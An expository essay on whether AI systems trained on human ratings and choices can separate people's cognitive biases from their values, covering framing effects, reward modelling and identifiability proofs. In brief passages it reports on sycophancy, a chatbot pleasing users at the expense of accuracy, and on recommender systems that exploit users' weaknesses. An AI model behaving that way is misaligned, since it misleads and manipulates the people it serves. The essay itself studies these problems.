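# Whether cognitive biases can be separated from values when AI systems learn from human judgements

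## Biases, values and how AI systems learn from human judgements

AI systems such as chatbots learn what people want from the text people write, the options they choose and the ratings they give. These reflect people's values, but also their cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from some standard of good reasoning. Researchers in computer science, economics, psychology and philosophy disagree about whether a system can learn the values without the biases, even when the judgements are ordinary ones.

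Suppose an AI company pays people to compare draft answers from a medical chatbot. Two drafts recommend the same heart operation. One gives the five-year survival rate as 90%, and the other gives the five-year mortality rate as 10%. A rater prefers the treatment in the first draft. The company will use this choice to train the chatbot, so it needs to know whether the rater has revealed a value or made an error.

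Psychologists call the pattern a framing effect, which is a change in judgement caused by a different description of the same facts. *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982) reports an early medical experiment. In it, 238 patients with chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians imagined that they had lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. Some read the outcomes as probabilities of living and others as probabilities of dying. All three groups found surgery substantially more attractive when the outcomes were described as probabilities of living.

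The psychologist Gigerenzer (2015), in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, rejects the conclusion that the rater made an error, even though both drafts describe the same operation with the same outcomes. A patient needs to know whether survival is higher with the operation or without it, and neither figure answers that. However, speakers tend to hint at the answer through their choice of words. Gigerenzer cites experiments in which 80–94% of participants chose the survival wording when fewer patients would survive without surgery, and fewer participants chose it when more patients would survive without it. A listener who hears "90% survive" therefore has some reason to take it as a recommendation.

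This defence works less well for the rater than for the patient. If the chatbot produced the two wordings by chance, the choice of words carries no recommendation, and a rater who reads one into it is mistaken after all. Gigerenzer also points to a review of 40 framing studies that found the effect for surgery but no evidence of it for medication or immunisation, or where people made real decisions rather than hypothetical ones like the rater's.

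Or the rater may know that the figures match but think that a chatbot should break medical news gently, which would be a respectable value. The company would record the same click on the same draft whichever explanation is true.

### What makes a judgement a bias

In this debate, a value is something a person cares about for its own sake, as distinct from how well they reason about getting it. A preference is a ranking of one option over another. Expressed preferences are what people chose or said, while underlying preferences are what they would want if they made no errors, assuming such preferences exist.

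"Bias" is more ambiguous. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, trace the sense used here to the research programme that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began in the 1970s, where a bias is a systematic deviation from the "(putative)" standards of probability and expected utility theory (the theory that people should weigh the worth of each outcome by its probability). In everyday use the word often means prejudice against a group, and statisticians use it for an estimator that is off target on average. The qualifier "putative" is important because calling a judgement biased assumes a standard, and researchers use at least three that can conflict: logic and probability, consistency, and the person's own goals.

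*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known example from logic and probability, in which people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate with a record of activism. Most judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Gigerenzer counts the same answer as social intelligence, because people try to work out what the questioner means, which is sensible in conversation. The "error" largely disappears when researchers ask the question differently.

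People can make their beliefs more consistent while making them fit the evidence less well. In *Structural Rationality*, Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe someone who believes that he is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that he has overcooked the eggs. He can restore consistency by giving up any one of these beliefs, including the belief that he overcooked the eggs, even though he did.

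Gigerenzer recalls that Harry Markowitz, who won a Nobel Prize for a method of calculating the best investment portfolio, ignored it when he saved for his own retirement and divided his money equally among the options. Equal division was a crude shortcut by the standard of his method, but it did better in six of seven investment situations when other researchers compared the two. The result depends on the uncertainty of stock markets, where the method has to use estimates. The method would do better than the shortcut at a roulette wheel, where every probability is known.

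Polonioli (2015), in *The uses and abuses of the coherence–correspondence distinction*, reports the view that only beliefs can be accurate or inaccurate, which would mean that nobody can check a preference against the facts as they can check the answer about Linda. Polonioli thinks that other tests, such as whether a preference is adaptive, might still apply. If the view is right, preferences have to be judged mainly by whether they are consistent and whether they serve the person's goals, and both tests are fairly limited. A person who chooses surgery under one wording and radiation under the other is inconsistent, but the inconsistency does not show which choice was the mistake.

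Goals fail in another way, because the goal itself is often in doubt. In *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, Davey (2018) interviewed the AI researcher Owain Evans, who gave the example of someone who has promised to clean the house but goes to a party after a last-minute invitation. This might be weakness of will, or the person might value living for the moment. Evans raised the example as a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a person's values from observed behaviour.

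### Bias and noise

Human judgements also contain random errors. A rater may be tired, skip a line or click the wrong button, and the mistake is as likely to favour one answer as the other. A company can reduce the effect of this noise by collecting more ratings.

Averaging more ratings reduces random error but does not remove a bias that all raters share. Each rating can be written as v + b + e, where v is what the answer is worth to the rater, b is the shared bias, and e is a random error that is zero on average. The average of n independent ratings is then v + b plus a random remainder, whose typical size shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Collecting a hundred times as many ratings cuts that typical size to a tenth but does not change b.

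Researchers can mistake random error for bias. Gigerenzer gives the example of a classic study that seemed to show that people overestimate small risks and underestimate large ones. Random error alone can produce this pattern, because when guesses correlate only loosely with the truth, guesses about extreme cases tend to fall closer to the middle than the true values do. A later reanalysis attributed most of the apparent bias to this effect.

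### How judgements enter a model

Human judgement enters a language model by three routes, in the order in which developers usually train it.

The earliest stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. A model with only this training is called a base model. To predict text well, the model must predict what people would write, including their errors. If medical authors tend to quote survival rates for operations they favour, a model that predicts their articles well will link survival rates with favourable verdicts. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), which tests 45 language models for eight cognitive biases, also starts from the expectation that models that learn to reproduce human writing tend to reflect human-like biases. The text also includes psychology textbooks that explain those biases, which becomes important below.

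The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples or feedback. In its simplest form, people write good answers to sample requests and the model learns to imitate them. The model therefore learns from the writers' judgements about what a good answer looks like. A writer who always gives the survival rate rather than the death rate, whether out of kindness or habit, teaches the model to do the same.

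The third route is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, a form of fine-tuning that trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Raters compare pairs of answers, as in the surgery case. Developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. Raters see only a small part of what the chatbot produces during this training, and the reward model scores the rest. If the reward model has learned to give higher scores to answers that use survival rates, it will do so even for answers that no rater has read.

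To get from comparisons to scores, developers need an assumption about how a rater's choices relate to what the rater values. The usual one is the Boltzmann-rational model, according to which people choose better options more often, with some random error:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r is the reward function, which represents the rater's values by assigning a number to each answer. The parameter β measures how reliably the rater's choices follow those numbers. If A is worth one unit more than B, the rater picks A about 73% of the time when β is 1 and about 99% when β is 5. If β is zero or the two answers are worth the same, the rater picks each half the time.

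Since β and r appear only as a product, doubling one and halving the other leaves every probability unchanged, so developers normally fix β at a constant. Horter and colleagues point out that this assumes every departure from the rater's values is uniform random noise, with no systematic part.

In the surgery case, suppose the two drafts are worth the same to raters, but three in four choose the survival wording because of the framing effect. The formula cannot produce a 75% majority from equal rewards, so with β fixed at 1, the data fit only if the survival wording scores about 1.1 units higher (the natural logarithm of 3). The reward function then contains the bias, and nothing in it distinguishes the bias from a value. More ratings with the same split would make the 1.1 estimate more precise without removing the bias.

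### Three questions about a biased model

Three questions about a model trained this way are easily confused: whether it shows a bias in its own behaviour, whether it can recognise that bias in people, and whether it treats the bias as a preference to satisfy.

Behavioural tests give a model the same facts in two wordings. Wang and Redelmeier (2024) did this with clinical cases in *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*. Petrova (2025) reports in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* that GPT-4, now an old model, recommended lung cancer surgery in 75% of its responses when the case gave survival statistics and 12% when it gave mortality statistics. That is a gap of 63 points, compared with 34 in earlier studies of physicians. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no framing effect in that case, so training on human text does not automatically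 produce the bias.

Newer models still react to wording, though less strongly. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for advice on 240 high-stakes decisions, stating each probability once as a gain and once as a loss. The advice changed between "yes", "no" and "uncertain" in 32.4% of the comparisons. Nearly all of these changes were to or from "uncertain", and the advice switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63% of the comparisons.

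A result of this kind shows that wording affects a model's answer but doesn't show which answer is right. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) found large framing gaps in all six models they tested, but they treat choosing the safe option as a preference and don't claim that it is better or worse than the gamble.

Models can be very good at recognising biases, but that is a separate skill from avoiding them. Horter and colleagues gave ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking pairs of answers from a set of 205 questions on eight biases, and it picked out the more biased answer 98% of the time. In a small study, *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases*, Wang and Redelmeier (2025) added a warning about cognitive biases to ten medical cases. With the warning, the OpenAI model they tested discussed biases more than 100 times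 as often and gave responses that were 50% longer, but its overall bias fell by only 6.9%.

Whether a model caters to a bias depends on what its training rewards. Davey gives the example of YouTube's recommendation algorithm, which was designed to keep users engaged and led a researcher from videos of political rallies to white nationalist propaganda. In effect, the algorithm treated an attraction to extreme material as a preference to satisfy. Evans would prefer systems that "help us better pursue our long-term preferences".

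A hospital's marketing system could pass both of the other tests and still exploit the bias. It might assess the operation identically under either wording, correctly predict that patients will be put off by the word "dead", and therefore print only the survival rate. Gigerenzer recommends printing both the survival rate and the death rate.

A model's behaviour may not reveal why it agrees with a mistaken user. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* uses a simulated patient who holds to a wrong self-diagnosis throughout the consultation. A chatbot that ends up agreeing may have missed the patient's bias, reasoned from the patient's false premise, or detected the error and gone along with it. *FramingQA* (2026) similarly distinguishes the framing effect, where a model reasons from a false presupposition in the question, from sycophancy, where it produces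 answers that please the user at the expense of accuracy. Better reasoning might correct the framing effect, but it would do little for a model whose training rewards agreement.

The literature contains four positions on whether anyone, human or machine, can tell a rater's errors from the rater's values. The first is that researchers can model a bias mathematically and subtract it, leaving the values. The second is that behaviour alone can never distinguish a bias from a value. The third is that people should decide which is which by reflecting on their own judgements. The fourth and most radical is that there are no separate values beneath the biases.

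## The view that biases can be modelled and subtracted

In the surgery case, the framing effect added about 1.1 units to the score of the survival wording. A company that knew this could subtract 1.1 units from the score of every answer that gives a survival rate, and the two drafts would score the same. The first of the four positions generalises this correction. If people's errors follow regular patterns, researchers can describe those patterns mathematically, and a system can use the description to infer what people were aiming at.

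People often allow for one another's biases when working out what someone wants. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. People commonly underestimate how long a task will take, so the student probably misjudged the work and wanted to finish on time, rather than wanting to lose sleep and miss the deadline. This inference depends on knowing which way people err. Someone who knew only that people make random mistakes could not rule out that the student had overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

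Any method of learning from human judgements also has to assume something about how people err. The Boltzmann-rational model assumes that they err only at random, and psychologists have decades of evidence against this. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), a paper on modelling what raters believe, cites the economists Kőszegi and Rabin for the more hopeful claim that mistakes are systematic and that behaviour can reveal them.

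Computer scientists use the term "planner" for the decision procedure, biases included, that turns a person's reward function into behaviour. If researchers know the planner, they can search for the reward function that would have produced the behaviour they observed.

### Inferring preferences and biases together

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, applied this approach to people who give in to temptation. One of their examples is a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A system could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

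They modelled temptation with hyperbolic discounting, a formula from psychology for how people weigh the future. A reward that arrives after a delay d counts for only a fraction of its full worth:

weight = 1 / (1 + kd)

The constant k sets how impatient the person is. If k is 1 and delays are in days, $100 today counts as 100 and $110 tomorrow counts as 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are delayed by a month, they count as about 3.2 and 3.4, so the person would rather wait the extra day for the $110. When the month is up, the preference reverses. Someone who discounted each day of delay by the same percentage would never switch like this.

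Evans and colleagues apply the formula to a walk to lunch. Alice can eat at a vegetarian cafe or at either of two identical donut stores. She sets off on the shortest route to the cafe, which passes the second donut store, but ends up eating at that store. Suppose the cafe is worth 10 to her and a donut 6, with k still at 1 and delays now measured in steps. At the start, the nearer donut store is five steps away and the cafe eight, so the donut counts as 6/6 = 1 and the cafe as 10/9, or about 1.1. She heads for the cafe. When she is one step from the second donut store and three from the cafe, the donut counts as 6/2 = 3 and the cafe as 10/4 = 2.5, so she goes in for a donut.

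Alice is what economists call a naive planner, because she does not foresee that her ranking will change. Beth has the same tastes but foresees the change, which makes her a sophisticated planner. She takes a longer route to the cafe to avoid the second donut store.

A model that allows only random error has to attribute part of Alice's walk to chance. If she wanted a donut, she should have gone to the nearer store, and if she wanted the cafe, she should have kept walking. If she often ends up with a donut, the model will also infer that she likes donuts best.

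The algorithm that Evans and colleagues built considers many possible people at once. Each is a combination of tastes, beliefs about which restaurants are open, a type of planner, a value of k and an amount of random error. The algorithm calculates how likely each of these people would be to take the observed walk, and then applies Bayes' rule:

P(person | actions) ∝ P(actions | person) × P(person)

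If Alice knows which restaurants are open, two explanations of her walk remain. Either her choices contain a lot of random error, or she is a naive planner who prefers the cafe to donuts, but not strongly enough to resist the donuts.

In another test, the algorithm received data on three lunches by the same person, who ate donuts twice and once took Beth's longer route to the cafe. It gave a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe. A version that didn't model temptation inferred a preference for donuts and treated the trip to the cafe as noise.

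Evans and colleagues then compared the algorithm with human judges. They showed 120 people one of the two walks, along with two earlier lunches that suggested the walker liked the cafe. These judges rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's walk and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. Other judges, who did not see the earlier lunches, more often wrote that the walker had a false belief or an ordinary preference. For example, Alice might not have known that the nearer donut store was open, or she might have liked the second one better. The algorithm's three highest-scoring explanations matched those of the judges who had not seen the lunches.

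For the three lunches, 54% of 50 judges thought the person preferred the cafe. The margin of error was seven points, so the judges may have been evenly split. Using human judges as the standard is also a problem, because their agreement with the algorithm shows that it reasons about other people much as they do, and they could be wrong too. Evans and colleagues list finding another standard as a priority for later work.

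Later researchers have applied the method to other errors. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) uses people's actions to estimate how limited attention affects their plans. For example, a cyclist who rides through a pothole may not have noticed it, and standard inverse reinforcement learning can misinterpret such behaviour.

### Learning the biases from data

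Evans and colleagues had to decide in advance which biases to look for, and a wrong choice can lead a system to infer the wrong preferences. Shah and colleagues imagine a system that wrongly attributes the graduate student's late nights to hyperbolic discounting. It might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

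Shah and colleagues therefore asked whether a system could learn the planner from data. It can't do so without some assumptions, because any behaviour fits any reward function if the planner can be anything at all, as earlier researchers had proved. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and then tried two settings. In one, the system was given the person's rewards for some of the tasks and learned the planner from how the person acted in them. In the other, it was given no rewards, but the researchers assumed that the person planned fairly well. The system started from a perfect planner and adjusted its estimates of the planner and the rewards together.

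The experiments used simulated people who walked across 14-by-14 grids. Seven squares on each grid carried rewards or penalties. Some of the simulated people planned perfectly, and others were naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. Each of the six types also had a version that made random errors. A neural network served as the planner. Shah and colleagues scored each method by how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred values.

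| Method | Average over all 12 types | Perfect planner | Perfect planner plus random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes perfect planning | 67% | 87% | 9% |
| Network, assumes random errors only | 80% | 74% | 91% |
| Network, learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 90% | 87% | 91% |
| Network, learns the planner from a near-perfect start | 86% | 89% | 91% |
| Exact calculation, assumes near-perfect planning | 72% | 98% | 9% |

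Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average, but a neural network only approximates planning, which reduced the reward it recovered. When the simulated person planned perfectly, an exact calculation recovered 98% of the reward, compared with 87% for the network that had learned from known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the biases.

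Their own figures support that conclusion only for people who make no random errors. The exact calculation made no allowance for biases, yet it scored 96% or more for most of the biased types without random errors. It scored 9% for an otherwise perfect planner who made random errors, as real people often do.

Without the near-perfect start, joint training recovered only about 3% of the reward, so the data did little to identify the biases until the researchers added an assumption about how well people plan.

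These results are from 2019 and concern a small network in a simple simulated world. They do not show how a much larger network would perform.

### When errors reveal more than good planning

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a person's errors can make their values easier to infer for a system that models those errors.

Behaviour is informative only if it varies with what the person wants. A perfectly rational person who prefers A to B picks A every time, whether A is better by one unit or by five. A person who follows the Boltzmann-rational model picks A more reliably when it is better by five. An observer who sees enough choices can therefore tell how strong the Boltzmann-rational person's preference is, but not the perfectly rational person's.

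Systematic errors can help in the same way. Chan and colleagues gave each driver in a simulation one of four sets of preferences. Drivers who planned well ahead merged between two other cars regardless of how much they cared about speed. Short-sighted drivers drove off the road to overtake if they cared a lot about speed, and otherwise merged too. Watching a short-sighted driver removed about half of the uncertainty about its preferences, while watching a far-sighted driver removed almost none.

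They also tested eight kinds of error in small random environments. Seven, at some strength, allowed better inference than perfect rationality did. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses.

All of this assumes that the system models the errors correctly. When Chan and colleagues modelled systematically biased people as merely noisy, the system could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person may take a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far off to notice. A system that models only random errors would infer that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one.

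An approximate model was often enough to avoid the worst of this. A system given the kind of error but not its strength usually did better than one that treated errors as random. But the system needed a precise model to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one.

Chan and colleagues used simulated people because researchers cannot directly observe a real person's reward function. They could ask people what they value or infer it from their choices, but either method requires assuming which biases affected the responses, and the experiment would not show whether that assumption was wrong. This limits the evidence for the whole approach, since most of its successes come from simulations in which the researchers specified both the values and the biases.

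### How accurate the model has to be

No model of human error will be perfect, so the view depends on how small mistakes in the model affect the inferred values. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proved one discouraging and one encouraging result.

The discouraging result is that a tiny error in the model of a person can lead the system to infer the opposite of her values. Imagine someone who sets a dial anywhere between 0 and 1. She wants low settings, and a Boltzmann-rational model describes her well, except that she hugely overrates settings in a narrow range right next to 1. If the only recorded choice falls in that range, the system infers that she wants high settings. The range can be as narrow as one likes, so the model can be almost exactly right by the usual measure of the distance between two probability distributions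 (the KL divergence). Hong and colleagues proved that, when actions vary continuously, they can construct such a person for any assumed model and any set of recorded choices.

They consider this unlikely in practice because the quirk has to sit exactly on the recorded choices. Their encouraging result rules out such cases with a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the value of something makes a person less likely to take a certain action, raising it further must not make the action more likely again. Under this condition:

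expected squared error in the values ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between model and person

The constant c measures how sharply the observed choices favour one set of values over others. Halving the divergence halves the largest possible error.

The limit can still be very loose. For short-sightedness, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by the gap between two discount factors, multiplied by several terms. If the model assumes that a reward keeps 98% of its worth with each step of delay and the true figure is 90%, one of those terms is 1/(0.02 × 0.10), or 500. A guarantee this loose shows that better models help, but not that any particular model is good enough. The condition can also fail in simple cases, and a developer who relied on the guarantee anyway might get the values badly wrong without noticing.

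Hong and colleagues also tested ten human volunteers, who played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The volunteers misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The system had to infer the pad's position from how they flew. Its error fell as the researchers moved the assumed model of the player from near-perfect play towards the way people really played.

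This experiment avoids the difficulty that Chan and colleagues describe, because the game set the goal and the researchers knew what it was. In the surgery case, nobody assigned the rater a goal. The experiment is also very simple, since the unknown value was a single number. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one set of values fits the behaviour best, and leave open what happens when several fit equally well.

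A single correction for all raters can also be too coarse. Some raters ignore the wording of the surgery drafts, so subtracting 1.1 units from their judgements would introduce an error. Horter and colleagues make a similar objection to earlier methods that set one level of rationality for a whole situation, because those methods also discount the raters who avoided the bias.

### Language models as a source of knowledge about human error

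A language model might supply the missing model of the person, since its training text describes human mistakes of every kind. Horter and colleagues found that a model can be very good at recognising biases. But in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) found that models from 2024 were poor at predicting what people will do.

Researchers asked language models to predict how people had chosen between gambles, such as a certain $5 or an even chance of $10, in 9,831 problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of always taking the gamble that pays more on average, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48. When asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, GPT-4o came closer to what humans had chosen than when asked to predict humans.

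A system with this model of people would not predict the bias, so it would treat a biased choice as good evidence of a value. The subtraction view is meant to prevent this mistake.

Liu and colleagues also asked the models to infer preferences from choices. Each model compared 47 decisions and judged which ones showed the strongest liking for a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking, and both were close to the ranking predicted by assuming that everyone chooses rationally. People also tend to overestimate how rational others are, so the human judges in the restaurant study are a weaker standard than they seemed.

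Newer language models may predict people better. Liu and colleagues also note that fairly simple machine learning models can predict choices between gambles if trained on records of such choices. Such a model can be accurate without separating a dislike of risk from an error about probability.

### Testing for a bias by intervening

A system that interacts with a person can also run a test. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this mathematically for a user who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates, like slot machines. The user learns from experience, and the system observes only which options the user picks.

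Observing a user's choices is not enough to identify a fixed bias. Suppose that a user fails to notice one success in five. A machine that pays out half the time will seem to her to pay out 40% of the time, so she will behave exactly like an unbiased user whose machine does pay out 40% of the time. Biechy and colleagues proved that no method can distinguish these two users from their choices alone, however many choices are observed.

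Confirmation bias depends on what the user already believes. A user with this bias tends to see a failure as a success when she expected a success, especially if she is confident, so she may stay with an inferior option forever. A system can detect the bias by making her favourite option fail several times in a row and observing her next choice. An unbiased user will probably switch, while a biased user will probably stay. Biechy and colleagues give a formula for how many failures the system needs to reach a chosen level of accuracy, if the user starts out confident enough.

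The same test does not help with the user who misses one success in five, because she sees every failure correctly. It also requires the researchers to know what form the bias would take, and the system to deliberately make people's choices fail.

### Whether knowledge of biases is safe

If the subtraction method works, it gives the system a detailed account of each user's weaknesses. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) object in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that a system can use this knowledge to exploit people.

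They illustrate the danger with a simulated recommendation system that picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day and tries to get the user to finish it. Some features of a video, such as its genre and story, appeal to the user's preferences, while others, such as cliffhangers, exploit the user's weaknesses. Both make the user more likely to finish the video, but only the match with their preferences benefits the user, who could have spent the time on something else.

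A system given both the users' preferences and their weaknesses got users to finish about 77% of the videos and left them worse off than if they had done something else. A system that always chose the video the user would like best got users to finish about 46% and left them better off. Among systems that started with partial information, the one given only the weaknesses exploited them from the first day. The one given only the preferences did the least harm at first, but its recommendations got worse for users as it learned their weaknesses from what they watched.

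Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is safer for a system to learn values directly than to learn biases first and deduce the values from behaviour. A system that knows only what people want has to offer them something they want. To learn values directly, it needs people to label some things as values or to tell it, for example, that moral values matter more than tastes. Gorman and Armstrong call these normative assumptions: assumptions about good reasoning or plausible values that behaviour alone does not supply.

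A defender of subtraction can reply that the harm in the simulation came from the system's goal. The system that served users well also had full knowledge, but its goal was their enjoyment rather than completed videos. Gorman and Armstrong worry mainly about the period before developers get the goal right. They expect developers to add normative assumptions by trial and error, and during that time a system that already understood people's weaknesses could do a lot of damage.

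Labels also have problems. Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list of normative assumptions would be too complex to write by hand, and they acknowledge that people often do not say what they really want.

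## The view that behaviour alone cannot tell a bias from a value

Gorman and Armstrong's call for normative assumptions builds on an earlier theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argued that no amount of data on a person's behaviour is enough for a system to work out what the person values, even if the data cover everything the person does and would do in any other situation.

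People who hold this view can accept that biases and values both exist. They deny only that behaviour shows which is which.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann represent a person's behaviour as a policy, written π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. They explain the policy with a planner p and a reward function R, which gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A pair (p, R) is a possible explanation if it produces the right policy:

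p(R) = π

The subtraction view supplies p and solves for R. If the system knows neither, the task resembles finding two numbers from their product.

Any reward function R can fit the observed behaviour exactly if it is paired with a planner that ignores R and always outputs the observed policy, π. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, and Shah and colleagues started from the same fact when they tried to learn the planner from data.

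Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. For example, doubling every reward does not change any choices, but this ambiguity is harmless because the person's ranking of the options stays the same. Other ambiguities disappear if the system observes a perfectly rational person in enough different environments, but ambiguity about the planner remains however many it observes.

Economists call this kind of difficulty an identification problem. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people's choices alone are not enough to determine their rewards, beliefs and how much they discount the future. Economists make progress by making further assumptions. For example, if they assume that a player who is serving cares only about winning the game, they can estimate the player's beliefs from their choices.

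### Five explanations of one buyer

Armstrong and Mindermann's main example of a bias is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts a later judgement. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods.

A simplified example shows how the argument works. A buyer sees a random number and then bids for a box of chocolates. Her whole policy is to bid $10 after a low number and $20 after a high one.

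The sensible explanation is that the number doesn't change what the chocolates are worth to her. Suppose $10 is the right bid, so R gives 1 to a bid of $10 and 0 to a bid of $20, whatever the number. Her planner picks the better bid after a low number but always picks $20 after a high one.

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three other explanations that they call degenerate:

- An indifferent planner with zero reward. The buyer values nothing, and her planner simply follows the policy.
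- A greedy planner, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward, together with a reward of 1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else. She values paying more after a high number.
- An anti-greedy planner, which picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, together with the negative of that reward function. She hates every bid she makes and makes it anyway.

They also show that anyone can reverse the sensible explanation. For any planner p, they define −p as the planner that treats every reward function as if it were its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Two reversals cancel out:

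(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Under −R, the right bid for the buyer is $20 whether the number is low or high. Her reversed planner picks the worse bid after a low number and $20 after a high one, so her bids are the same as before.

| Explanation | Bid she values after a low number | Bid she values after a high number | When she makes a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | $10 | $10 | After a high number |
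| Sign-flipped | $20 | $20 | After a low number |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Neither | Neither | Never |
| Greedy planner | $10 | $20 | Never |
| Anti-greedy planner | $20 | $10 | Always |

All five explanations predict her bids perfectly, but they have different implications for how a shopping system should bid on her behalf. It should always bid $10 under the sensible explanation and always bid $20 under the sign-flipped one. It should copy her under the greedy explanation and do the opposite of what she does under the anti-greedy one. Under the zero-reward explanation, any bid is as good as another.

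Most of these explanations are absurd, but a variant of the sign-flipped one is believable. Perhaps the chocolates really are worth $20 to her, and the low number pulled her bid down. Her two bids cannot rule this out because, as with the surgery wordings, their inconsistency does not show which one was the mistake.

### The cost of guessing

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) contains a short proof that a system in this position cannot do better than guess. If two possible worlds produce identical records of a person's behaviour but call for different actions, a procedure that uses only the records must give the same mix of answers in both. If it picks the right action for one world 70% of the time, it picks the right action for the other at most 30% of the time. Whatever the mix, it is wrong at least half the time in at least one of the worlds.

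Armstrong and Mindermann use a related result to measure how much the person could lose. The regret of a course of action is the reward that the best course would have earned minus the reward that this one earns. Everitt and colleagues had proved, for AI systems with unreliable reward signals, that whatever a system does, some reward function gives it at least half the largest regret possible:

largest regret of this course of action ≥ ½ × largest regret of any course of action

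This is because the best outcome under R is the worst under −R. For any course of action, the losses under R and −R add up to the difference between the best and worst outcomes under R, so one of them must be at least half that difference.

In the buyer's case, suppose that the right bid earns 1 and the wrong bid earns −1, but the shopping system does not know which is which. If it commits to one bid, it may earn 2 less than the right bid would have, which is the maximum loss. If it flips a coin, its average loss is 1 whichever bid is right. This is half the maximum, and no strategy can guarantee a smaller average loss.

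This is a worst case over every possible reward function, including those nobody would take seriously, so it does not show that a system is likely to do so badly. A developer who gives the absurd reward functions little weight can expect much better results, but must then decide which ones are absurd.

A peer reviewer for NIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, pointed out that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the bound and advised putting more emphasis on the argument about simplicity (NIPS, 2018).

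Armstrong and Mindermann compare the whole problem to the gap that the philosopher David Hume saw between "is" and "ought". Hume argued that nobody can derive a conclusion about what ought to be from facts alone. In their comparison, behaviour is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought". They also put the point in terms of probability. To calculate how likely a policy is, given a reward function, the system has to add up over all the planners the person might have:

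P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

Without P(p), the probability of each planner before any observation, this sum has no value.

The comparison with Hume is somewhat loose. What the buyer wants is arguably a fact about her, so the difficulty of inferring it from her bids could just be a lack of evidence. Hume's gap is clearer when someone calls one of her bids a mistake, because that judgement depends on a standard for how she ought to have bid.

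### Why a preference for simple explanations does not settle it

Scientists often face many hypotheses that fit the same data. For example, infinitely many curves fit any set of points on a graph, and researchers usually choose a simple one. This preference, known as Occam's razor, is the usual way to deal with results like the one above, so a system might consider every pair (p, R) that fits and choose the simplest.

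Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs something. Their argument has two steps. First, anyone who has a program for a pair can get the policy by running p on R, which takes only a few more symbols. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy:

K(p, R) ≥ K(π) − a small constant

Second, anyone who has a program for the policy can turn it into a degenerate pair with a few more symbols. For the indifferent planner, it is enough to add a reward of zero. The greedy planner needs a short loop that compares the available actions. So the degenerate pairs are hardly more complex than the policy:

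K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + a small constant

The degenerate pairs are therefore at most a small constant more complex than the simplest possible explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann proved this for any "reasonable" programming language, meaning one that can express these basic operations in short programs. Under the same condition, they also proved that the sign-flipped pair is about as complex as the pair it reverses, because the two differ only by two minus signs.

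They conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, and give several reasons for this.

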